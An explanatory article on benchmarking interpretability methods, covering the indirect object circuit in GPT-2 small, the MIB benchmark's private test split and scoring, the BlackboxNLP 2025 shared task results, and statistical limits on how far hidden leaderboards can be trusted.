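# Hidden test sets, renewed tasks and planted mechanisms in the evaluation of interpretability methods

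## How interpretability methods are scored and how a fixed test wears out

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training a language model, for example, adjusts millions or billions of numbers but leaves no record of what they do. An interpretability method takes a trained network (the target model) and returns a claim about how or why it behaves as it does. The claim might be a list of the parts that matter for some behaviour, a description in words of what one part does, or a warning that the network contains a hidden behaviour.

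Researchers usually judge which methods work by using a benchmark, a public set of tasks and networks on which every method gets a score. Scores on a fixed public set can rise without the methods getting better, because developers see the same test repeatedly and adjust to it. To guard against this, the owner of a test can hide part of it, run submitted methods on networks that the developers have never seen, replace the tasks from time to time, or have a red team (people who play the adversary) build something into a network for others to find. Each of these safeguards changes a different part of the test.

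### The indirect object task

An English speaker would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the indirect object. So does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This task, called indirect object identification, became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the indirect object as more likely than the subject 99.3% of the time.

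GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The explanation involves 26 of them and has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), uses that signal to steer later heads away from John. The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Researchers call such a subset of a network's components and connections a circuit when they claim it carries out a given task.

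Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by interfering with the network. The most common technique, activation patching, needs a counterfactual input, a second sentence that resembles the first but changes the thing under study. For the apple sentence it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", where no name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John is the right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The researcher first runs the network on the original sentence and stores its internal values, then runs it on the counterfactual. In the third run, the researcher swaps the value of a single component between the two and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the preference for "Mary" drops, that component mattered. If nothing changes, either the component is irrelevant or another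 part of the network can stand in for it.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does. To measure it for a circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside the circuit and compare the remainder with the full network. Wang and colleagues made this comparison using the gap between the raw scores for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 in the full network, and the circuit's average differed by 0.46, or 13%, giving a faithfulness of 87%. More recent work often rescales the measure so that 0 is the result with the whole network disabled and 1 is the full network's result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tests completeness, which requires that disabling the circuit reduce performance about as much as disabling the whole network.

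Some methods study units smaller than whole components. An attention head outputs a vector, a list of numbers, which can encode several concepts at once. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, encode both the name to avoid and the position where that name first appeared. A featurizer is a function that rewrites such a vector in new coordinates meant to match the concepts, so that a researcher can change the position without changing the name. To test a hypothesis, the researcher again makes a swap, replacing one coordinate with its value from a counterfactual run, and checks whether the model's output shifts as predicted.

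### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a network that came out of ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads at once, the gap between the names shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Faithfulness scores can't establish whether these backup heads belong to the mechanism, since a simpler circuit without them scored about as well. Only the completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

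High-scoring circuits can also differ for reasons other than backup heads. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the input words were. The circuits differed in structure but performed the same function, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance. A high score therefore shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task, but not that it is the only circuit that could have earned that score.

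Without an answer key, test designers can use either an intervention score or a planted mechanism. An intervention score, such as faithfulness, takes the network's own behaviour as the standard. A planted mechanism is a behaviour or circuit that someone trains or builds into the target model so that the right answer is known in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which relies mostly on intervention scores for four ordinary language models and adds one network that its makers trained to solve the indirect object task through a circuit they chose.

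### How scores rise while methods stand still

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the general problem to Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodharting is the loss of a measure's meaning once people optimise for it.

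Adaptive overfitting is a narrower problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term for implicit optimisation through repeated evaluation and tuning, which doesn't require cheating. A developer tries one setting, checks the score, tries another and keeps the better of the two. After fifty rounds, part of the gain may come from quirks of those test items and would disappear on new ones. The size of that part depends on the size of the test and how many times the developer checks the score.

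Testing on fresh items of the same kind will expose adaptive overfitting but not a metric that rewards the wrong thing, because scores on that metric will stay high on the fresh items too.

Interpretability research is exposed to both because it keeps returning to a few tasks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) called the indirect object circuit the most studied language model circuit in the literature. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task, partly to allow comparison with existing work. Mueller and colleagues warn in a footnote, "Studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions." Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. The footnote adds that new models and tasks could confirm that earlier advances were real. It does not measure the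 effect of hill-climbing or identify any method whose score was inflated.

### Five things a fixed suite holds constant

A fixed test suite keeps the same input examples, task, target model, metric and right answer from one submission to the next, so a developer can tune a method to any of the five.

The input examples are the most obvious part of a test to overfit. The usual data for the indirect object task combine a handful of sentence templates with eight objects, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) still lists: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the published circuit with the full network on a million pairs of sentences and counterfactuals. The divergence between their predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 in the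 worst case, and the worst cases often involved the kiss or the necklace. Nobody had tuned that circuit to a leaderboard, so the result shows only how much an average can hide. A developer who keeps removing connections as long as the average over eight objects stays good will also remove any connection that matters only for a ninth, and the score will not fall.

New sentences of the same type do not reveal whether a method has been tuned to the task itself. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits both on how well they perform the task and on their distance from the full network's behaviour. The distance score averages over circuits of many sizes; 0 is best and a random circuit gets roughly 0.7. One entry, which improved how connections are selected,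 scored between 0.01 and 0.04 for distance on the indirect object task in all four language models. On multiple-choice questions in Meta's Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45, while a simple baseline scored 0.09. It did well on multiple choice in two other models (0.08 and 0.07), so the failure is specific to one pairing of task and model and does not prove tuning. Still, the method would have looked near-perfect if the suite had contained only the indirect object task.

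The method that scores best on one target model can do much worse than its rivals on another. Mueller and colleagues compared exact activation patching of every connection, which is slow, with faster approximations. On GPT-2 small, the exact version had a distance score of 0.02 and one of the approximations 0.03, where lower is better, so a developer who tested only that model would choose the exact version. On Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba, the exact version scored 0.49 and the same approximation 0.01. They suggest that they may have run the exact version on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may predict poorly what happens when many are changed at once, but neither weakness is apparent in the GPT-2 results.

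A circuit's score depends heavily on how it is measured, so researchers who are free to choose the method can choose one that favors their result. Miller and colleagues took the published indirect object circuit, whose faithfulness was 87%, and changed only the way they disabled the rest of the network. Some reasonable-looking variants gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

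A benchmark removes that freedom by fixing the rule, but developers can then fit their output to it. Mueller and colleagues do this openly for their own baselines. They build circuits from one set of importance scores, using the highest values for one metric and the largest magnitudes, positive or negative, for the other. This is legitimate because the two metrics measure different things, but the underlying analysis of the network is the same in both cases. Featurizers raise a more serious version of the problem. In the 2025 competition, a non-linear featurizer beat the strongest baseline on several tests, but Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible functions can potentially locate features that are not in the model. They ask for further checks before anyone treats the gain as a discovery about the network.

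A published answer also becomes less useful for testing after a few years in print, because a language model may have memorized it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and graded its explanations of six circuits against the published ones. They also asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run experiments, and it listed the heads by layer and number, with the function of each. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score just by prompting it to recall the literature. Memory does not seem to explain all of the agent's performance, because when they scrambled the experimental results it received, its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the signal was noise. Milder noise made little difference, which could mean either that the agent recalled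 the answers or that it could still detect the signal.

Published answers can also be wrong. Earlier work labeled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A method tuned to agree with the literature would earn credit for repeating the label.

### What each safeguard changes

The safeguards differ in which of the five they replace.

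| Safeguard | What changes | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Private test split: the test owner holds back items and scores submissions on them | Input examples | Task, target model, metric |
| Tasks replaced in rounds | Task, and the input examples with it | Metric, often the target model |
| Submitted code run on unseen networks | Target model and right answer | Metric |
| Networks generated afresh | Target model and right answer | Metric |
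| Red team plants a mechanism | Target model and right answer | The rule for judging success |

Hidden test sets, renewed tasks and planted mechanisms do not by themselves repair a bad metric. Even when a mechanism is planted, the correct answer can depend on how the test removes a connection. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny networks that a tool called Tracr compiles directly from short programs, so the algorithm inside is known exactly. In one of these networks, a certain connection carries only information about the position of each character. That information is the same for every input, so patching in a value from another input changes nothing and the connection looks useless. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, and the connection looks essential. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had based their answer key on zeroing, then tested three circuit-finding algorithms that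 patched in values from other inputs. All three fell short of the key, and keeping it secret would not have corrected the mismatch. When Miller and colleagues redrew the key to match the algorithms' method and had all three score individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

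## The private test split of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that developers could tune their methods on public items and get their official scores on hidden ones. Everything except the final set of test items is public, including the tasks, target models and scoring rules.

### Tracks, tasks and models

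MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method must identify the components and connections that carry out a task. In the causal variable localization track, it must find where a network stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition, and supply a featurizer that isolates it.

Both tracks use the same four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect object task and arithmetic, in which the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits each, because researchers had studied both extensively. They chose the other two because they had not been studied extensively. One is a synthetic multiple-choice task about the colors of objects. Its prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model needs no outside knowledge. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions published in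 2018, with an Easy and a Challenge part. The causal variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of", which tests whether a method can separate a city's continent from its country and language.

The four ordinary target models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB focuses on model-task pairings with at least 75% accuracy, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would explain little. That leaves eleven pairings in the circuit track, and Llama-3.1 is the only model that appears in every task.

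The network with the known circuit, from the InterpBench collection, appears only in the circuit track. On this network, a method's score measures how well it ranks the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

### Public and private items

Arad and colleagues list the size of each split. Developers find their circuits or features on the training items and adjust their settings on the validation items. They can check their progress on the public test as often as they like.

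| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" reports 100,000 training items, 16,000 validation items and a single test set of 1,000 items for RAVEL, with no separate figure for a private test set.

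The indirect object task has the most thorough separation between public and private data. Its private sentences use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data, and Mueller and colleagues also keep the sentence templates separate. A circuit that works only for the eight public objects should therefore lose points on the private sentences, which it would not if they reused the public names, objects and templates.

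The other tasks are harder to keep private. In the arithmetic task, two operands between 0 and 99 allow only 10,000 ordered pairs, so a developer can test a method on every possible sum without seeing the private file. ARC's official test sets have 2,376 easy questions and 1,172 challenge questions, exactly twice the size of MIB's private sets, so MIB appears to have split each official set in half and published one half. If so, a developer could recover the private questions by removing the public ones from the full set, which has been online since 2018, but would still have to guess which counterfactual input MIB pairs with each question. The private items in the multiple-choice task are new, but there are only 50 of them, so each one changes an accuracy score by two percentage points.

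### How MIB scores a circuit

The circuit track uses the rescaled form of faithfulness, where 1 means a match with the full network:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's raw score for the right answer to the original input minus its raw score for the right answer to the counterfactual input. N is the full network, and C is the circuit, with everything outside it set to its counterfactual values. ∅ is the empty circuit, where every component has its counterfactual value. The empty circuit normally gives the counterfactual answer a higher score, so m(∅) is usually negative.

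A method can produce circuits of any size by keeping more or fewer connections, and each circuit has its own value of f. MIB therefore measures f at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and draws a curve through the results. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the distance score mentioned earlier, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better.

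An invented example with fewer sizes shows how the two scores work. Suppose the full network's preference is 3 and the empty circuit's is −2, so the denominator is 5.

| Connections kept | m(C), method A | f, method A | f, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Method A's CPR is the area under its curve. With straight lines joining the points, the area of each stretch is its width times its average height, and the four stretches add up to 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.60 = 1.07. Method A's CMD is the same calculation applied to the distance between f and 1, which gives 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.25. Method B has a CPR of 0.94 and a CMD of 0.06, so it does worse than method A on CPR but better on CMD.

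CPR can exceed 1 because some parts of a network make the right answer less likely. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the indirect object, which is the correct name. A circuit without such heads favors that name more strongly than the full network does, so its f rises above 1. This improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behavior.

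A curve's CPR can't differ from 1 by more than its CMD, because CMD counts all the area between the curve and the line f = 1. One entry in the 2025 competition has a CPR of 1.89 and a CMD of 0.02 for the indirect object task in GPT-2, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits. This fits the benchmark's own baselines, which select connections differently for each metric.

Small circuits have little influence on either score. Seven of the nine sizes are at or below 10% of the connections, so they cover a tenth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the connections and matched the network perfectly from then on would get a CMD of about 0.05, which looks excellent even though its smallest, most readable circuits all failed. Similarly, an improvement from 0.03 to 0.02 could mean that a method needs a third fewer connections to match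 the network. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to half the connections, and its curve then rose in a straight line to the full network, its CMD would be 0.75, about the same as a random circuit's.

### How MIB scores a featurizer

In the causal variable track, a small hand-written algorithm describes how the model might solve the task. An algorithm for addition could have a variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The developer claims that certain features of a vector inside the network hold this variable.

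MIB tests the claim with two inputs, such as 13 + 25, which needs no carry, and 17 + 25, which does. It first runs the algorithm on 13 + 25 with the carry taken from the second sum, which gives 48 instead of 38. It then makes the same change in the network. It runs the network on 13 + 25, rewrites the vector with the featurizer, replaces the claimed carry features with their values from the run on 17 + 25, and converts the vector back. The swap succeeds if the network now answers 48. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

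The strongest baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the vector by training on pairs like these to make the swaps work as often as possible. Held-out pairs are necessary because DAS is trained on the same task it is tested on.

### What developers upload and what the host runs

Developers do all the searching on their own machines. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, organized a competition based on MIB, and its *Shared Task* (2025) gives the rules.

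For the circuit track, a developer uploads files to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and submits the link with a name for the method. For each pairing of task and model, the files contain either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine lists, one for each circuit size, marking which of them belong to the circuit. If the files contain scores, the host builds the nine circuits by keeping the highest-scoring parts. The host then runs the nine circuits on the private items and computes CPR and CMD.

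A submission to the causal variable track consists of a trained featurizer, its inverse, and the positions of the features that supposedly hold the variable. Developers may also have to add Python code to load an unusual featurizer or to choose which words of each example to intervene on. The host must therefore run some outside code on the hidden items, but this code applies a finished featurizer rather than searching for a new one.

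The BlackboxNLP competition ran from May 14 to August 1, 2025, and allowed two submissions a week, not counting those that failed the formatting checks. It told entrants to develop their methods on the public validation and test sets. An entrant who used every slot could have seen private scores about 22 times, often for several pairings at once. This is far less feedback than a public test gives, but entrants could still use each new score to guide their next attempt.

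### The 2025 competition

Arad and colleagues report four teams and ten methods, though two of the teams shared eight of their nine members. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. One version averages the importance scores from three fast approximations of activation patching. Another uses fast scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to cut. Their hybrid version averages all four sets of scores.

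Yaniv Nikankin's team, which included two of the organizers, changed how scored connections are selected. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data, found that some connections seemed to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another, and dropped those connections. The finding is direct evidence that a circuit can depend on which training sentences the developer used, a weakness that new test items should expose. The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

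The best entries and the best baselines that Arad and colleagues list beside them compare as follows.

| Task and model | CPR, best baseline | CPR, best entry | CMD, best baseline | CMD, best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
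| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 1.87 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 1.04 | no entry | 0.11 | no entry |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | no entry | 0.18 | no entry |

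On CPR, the best entry beat the best baseline in five of the nine pairings with entries, three of them on the indirect object task. On CMD, it beat the best baseline in three pairings, by 0.01 each time. One of these was GPT-2 on the indirect object task, where exact activation patching had already scored 0.02 in the original benchmark paper. These results are more modest than the "notable performance gains" that Arad and colleagues describe, although most entries beat the specific baseline they were meant to improve.

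Even these comparisons may mix two test sets. Arad and colleagues label all the scores as private, but their baseline figures match the public-test figures that Mueller and colleagues had published, not the private-test figures in the same paper. If the entries were scored on the private items, part of each gain or loss could come from the difference between the two sets. This matters most for the indirect object task, where the private sentences have new names and objects, and for CMD, where most of the differences are only 0.01.

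The circuit results have five rows for submitted methods and eleven pairings, but only 21 of the 55 places for each metric have a score. Mondorf and colleagues entered only three pairings, all with the two smallest models, while Nikankin's team entered nine. The rules required at least two models, so partial entries were allowed, and Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams may have lacked memory, time or access to hardware. Still, nobody can tell from these results whether the method with the best CPR on GPT-2 would also score highest on an 8-billion-parameter model.

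No entrant has a score on the InterpBench model either, so the competition produced no comparison with a known circuit. The baselines show why one would have been useful. Two of them are approximations that differ mainly in whether they replace a disabled value with an average or with a value from a counterfactual input. On GPT-2, the average version got a CMD score of 0.29 and the counterfactual version got 0.03, where lower is better. On the known circuit, however, the average version ranked the true connections slightly better, with 0.78 against 0.73. Results from a single small network aren't enough to decide which score to trust, but a good CMD evidently does not guarantee the best match with the true connections.

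Only one team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered the causal variable track. It submitted two extensions of DAS. The first adds a small neural network to the featurizer during training. The second adds only a non-linear function that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the second method averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for ordinary DAS. The first method scored almost the same as the second. Gains elsewhere were smaller. The first method raised one multiple-choice variable in Llama-3.1 from 77% to 81% and the other from 94% to 95%, while the second scored 53% for the carried 1 in the addition task, one percentage point below DAS. RAVEL, which had the largest gains in this track, is the only task for which the organizers list no separate private test set.

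### What hidden items can catch

A private split is most useful against adaptive overfitting, because gains that came from quirks of the public sentences should shrink on the private ones. To detect this, a researcher needs the public and private scores for the same submission. Unfamiliar names and objects can make any circuit less faithful, so a drop in score is evidence of overfitting only if it is larger than the drop for a baseline that nobody tuned on the public test. The competition results give one score per method and pairing, so they do not allow this comparison.

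New sentences of the same type are much less useful for detecting tuning to a task or target model. Developers know in advance that MIB will include the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and they can choose different settings for each pairing of task and model until each public score is as high as possible. Hidden items were probably also unnecessary for finding the most striking failure in the competition, the CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1.

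The uploaded files also do not record how a developer found the circuit. An importance score might come from a general method that would work on any network, from months of adjustments to one model, or from the published list of 26 heads for the indirect object task. All three would produce files in the same format, and the host would score them in the same way. BlackboxNLP invited entrants to describe their methods in a report of up to four pages, but the host did not rerun the search. MIB therefore tests whether a particular circuit still works on new inputs. The leaderboard lists the result under the name of a method, but a high score does not show that the method would work on another network. Arad and colleagues also did not measure how long each method takes, so a slow search tailored to one model can outrank a quick general one.

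### Featurizers that learn the variable themselves

A sufficiently flexible featurizer can compute the variable itself and insert the result into the network, which makes it look as if the network was already using that variable. This problem remains even when the test inputs are completely new.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible in a very general setting. They studied alignment maps, reversible functions that rewrite a layer's vector in new coordinates, as the featurizers in MIB do. If the map may be any reversible function, then under five assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network:

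- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Each layer can still lead to any output if it receives the right values.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a unique vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the vector, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map has to turn the altered coordinates into a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, whether or not it ever computed the variable.

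Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this works in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a one-variable algorithm for the indirect object task. The variable records whether the two names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, which determines the name that should come next. The researchers trained maps of different complexity and scored them on held-out examples with interchange intervention accuracy, the metric that MIB uses.

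With a non-linear map, the match reached 100% in models with random weights. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so they had no learned mechanism to find. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps, which ordinary DAS uses, rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

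The held-out examples did not expose the false match, because the map had learned a rule that also worked on them, and keeping such examples secret would not have helped. New inputs may help if they differ more from the training data. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. MIB's private indirect object sentences, which use new names and objects, are therefore a stricter test than a random held-out sample. However, nobody submitted a featurizer for that task in the 2025 competition, so the methods that most needed the strictest part of the private split were never tested on it.

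It is uncertain how strongly the objection applies to Hirlimann's methods. According to Arad and colleagues, the added neural network operates only during training. If the uploaded featurizer leaves it out, the final map may be no more flexible than ordinary DAS. The more flexible of the two methods also gained almost nothing over the simpler one, which is slight evidence against the objection. But both use non-linear functions in training, and there are no published scores for either on a randomly initialized copy of the target model. This control would take fairly little compute. If a featurizer scored as well on random weights as on the trained model, its score would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

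Arad and colleagues called for further checks to address this problem, which they compare with an older one in interpretability. Researchers used to train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a network's internal values, and a powerful probe could memorize the property instead of finding it there. Sutter and colleagues add that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be, and they see no principled way to settle the same question for alignment maps. Allowing only linear maps would prevent this problem, but it would also miss any concept that a network stores non-linearly.

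The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but the workshop's next call contained no second round. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) instead announced a special track on reproducibility, citing evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. Seven of its eight organizers had also run the 2025 competition. BlackboxNLP asked entrants in the accompanying challenge to retest published interpretability results against random and trivial baselines, or on other models and datasets.

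## How far a hidden test set can be trusted

Every score returned from a hidden test reveals a little about its items. Computer scientists have worked out how fast this adds up and have designed leaderboards that reveal less. It is harder to guard against the test's owner, who may leak items, let some entrants publish only their best results, or have a stake in who wins.

### Luck among many submissions

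A method's average score on n hidden items estimates its true accuracy, the average it would get on an endless supply of items of the same kind. If the items are independent and each is scored between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

Now suppose developers submit k methods, all of which they chose before seeing any score. The chance that at least one of the k estimates is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ, such as 0.05, and solving for ε gives

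ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of their true values. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the same bound. The number of methods, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so ε grows slowly as methods are added. Going from one method to 104 raises ε from 0.04 to 0.06 on 1,000 items, and from 0.19 to 0.29 on 50 items, the size of MIB's private multiple-choice set.

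These margins are worst cases, and the average effect of luck can be seen in an example. A developer who submits two methods a week, the rate that the BlackboxNLP competition allowed, submits 104 in a year. Suppose all 104 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.8. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 0.057 on 50 items and 0.013 on 1,000. The highest of 104 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 0.94 on 50 items and 0.83 on 1,000. (An exact calculation, which accounts for scores being capped at 1, lowers the first figure to 0.93.) A better method with a true accuracy of 0.88, submitted once, would usually lose to the top scorer of the 104 on 50 items and beat it on 1,000.

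The example assumes that the methods succeed and fail independently. Variants of a single method tend to fail on the same items, so luck raises the best score less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is zero when all the methods are identical.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured such correlations among five versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They tested the versions on GSM8K, which has 1,319 math problems, and MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects. The versions' right and wrong answers on individual items had a correlation of about 0.90. But a leaderboard would rank the versions by the plain average of the two test results, and those averages had a correlation of only 0.46. In the example with 50 items, the lucky score of 0.94 would fall to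 about 0.84 if the correlation were 0.90, but only to about 0.90 if it were 0.46.

The two correlations differ because the smaller test has 9% of the items but causes 91% of the random variation in the average. MIB's leaderboard also shows an average that gives every column equal weight. If all items are equally noisy, a column based on 50 multiple-choice items contributes twenty times as much random variation as one based on 1,000 items, so chance differences on a few dozen questions about colors can decide the order of methods with similar averages.

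Many published leads are too small to show which entry is better, even when nobody submits repeatedly. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbors on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models on 28,659 items. In 391 pairs, the lead was not statistically significant. MIB's private sets are much smaller, and Arad and colleagues give no error bars for the competition's CPR and CMD scores. Hoeffding's inequality can't supply them, because both scores come from ratios with no fixed maximum. The host could instead recompute each score on many random resamples of the private items and report how much the score varies.

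### Attempts that build on earlier scores

The bound no longer holds once a developer uses a score to design the next submission, because the new method then depends on the same items that will be used to judge it. The error can grow like √(k/n) instead of √(ln(k)/n). Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the hidden answers are n yes/no labels:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses and note their scores.
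2. Throw away every list that scored below one half.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

On a hidden test of n items, each surviving list matches slightly more than half of the answers, with an average excess of about 0.4/√n. When k lists vote, their excesses add up in proportion to k, but the random noise grows only as √k. The advantage on each item therefore grows like √(k/n). The final list can score far above one half on the hidden test, although it would be right only half the time on new items.

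For 1,000 hidden labels, a normal approximation gives these expected scores:

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 104 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

A BlackboxNLP entrant could make about 22 submissions at most. With that many, voting is no better than picking the list that scored highest by luck. The weekly limit on submissions therefore did protect the test set, at least for tasks with 1,000 private items.

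Developers could not run this exact attack on MIB, because they upload circuits rather than answers. They could do something similar by submitting random variations of a circuit and keeping the connections that appear most often in the high-scoring ones. A circuit is much harder to fit to particular items than a list of answers, so the gain should be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it.

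Ordinary research habits can have the same effect as an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes. The analyst picks the attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation is confirmed in the held-out data, combines the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tests it on the same held-out data. All the attributes and labels were random noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out data.

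A determined or careless developer can cause overfitting that grows as √(k/n), but real competitions often show less. Blum and Hardt studied 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, and found little overfitting. They suggest that many participants use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, which reveals little about the hidden items.

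### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt turned this harmless habit into a rule for the host. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better, and requires a step size η:

1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best reported so far by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it and record it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

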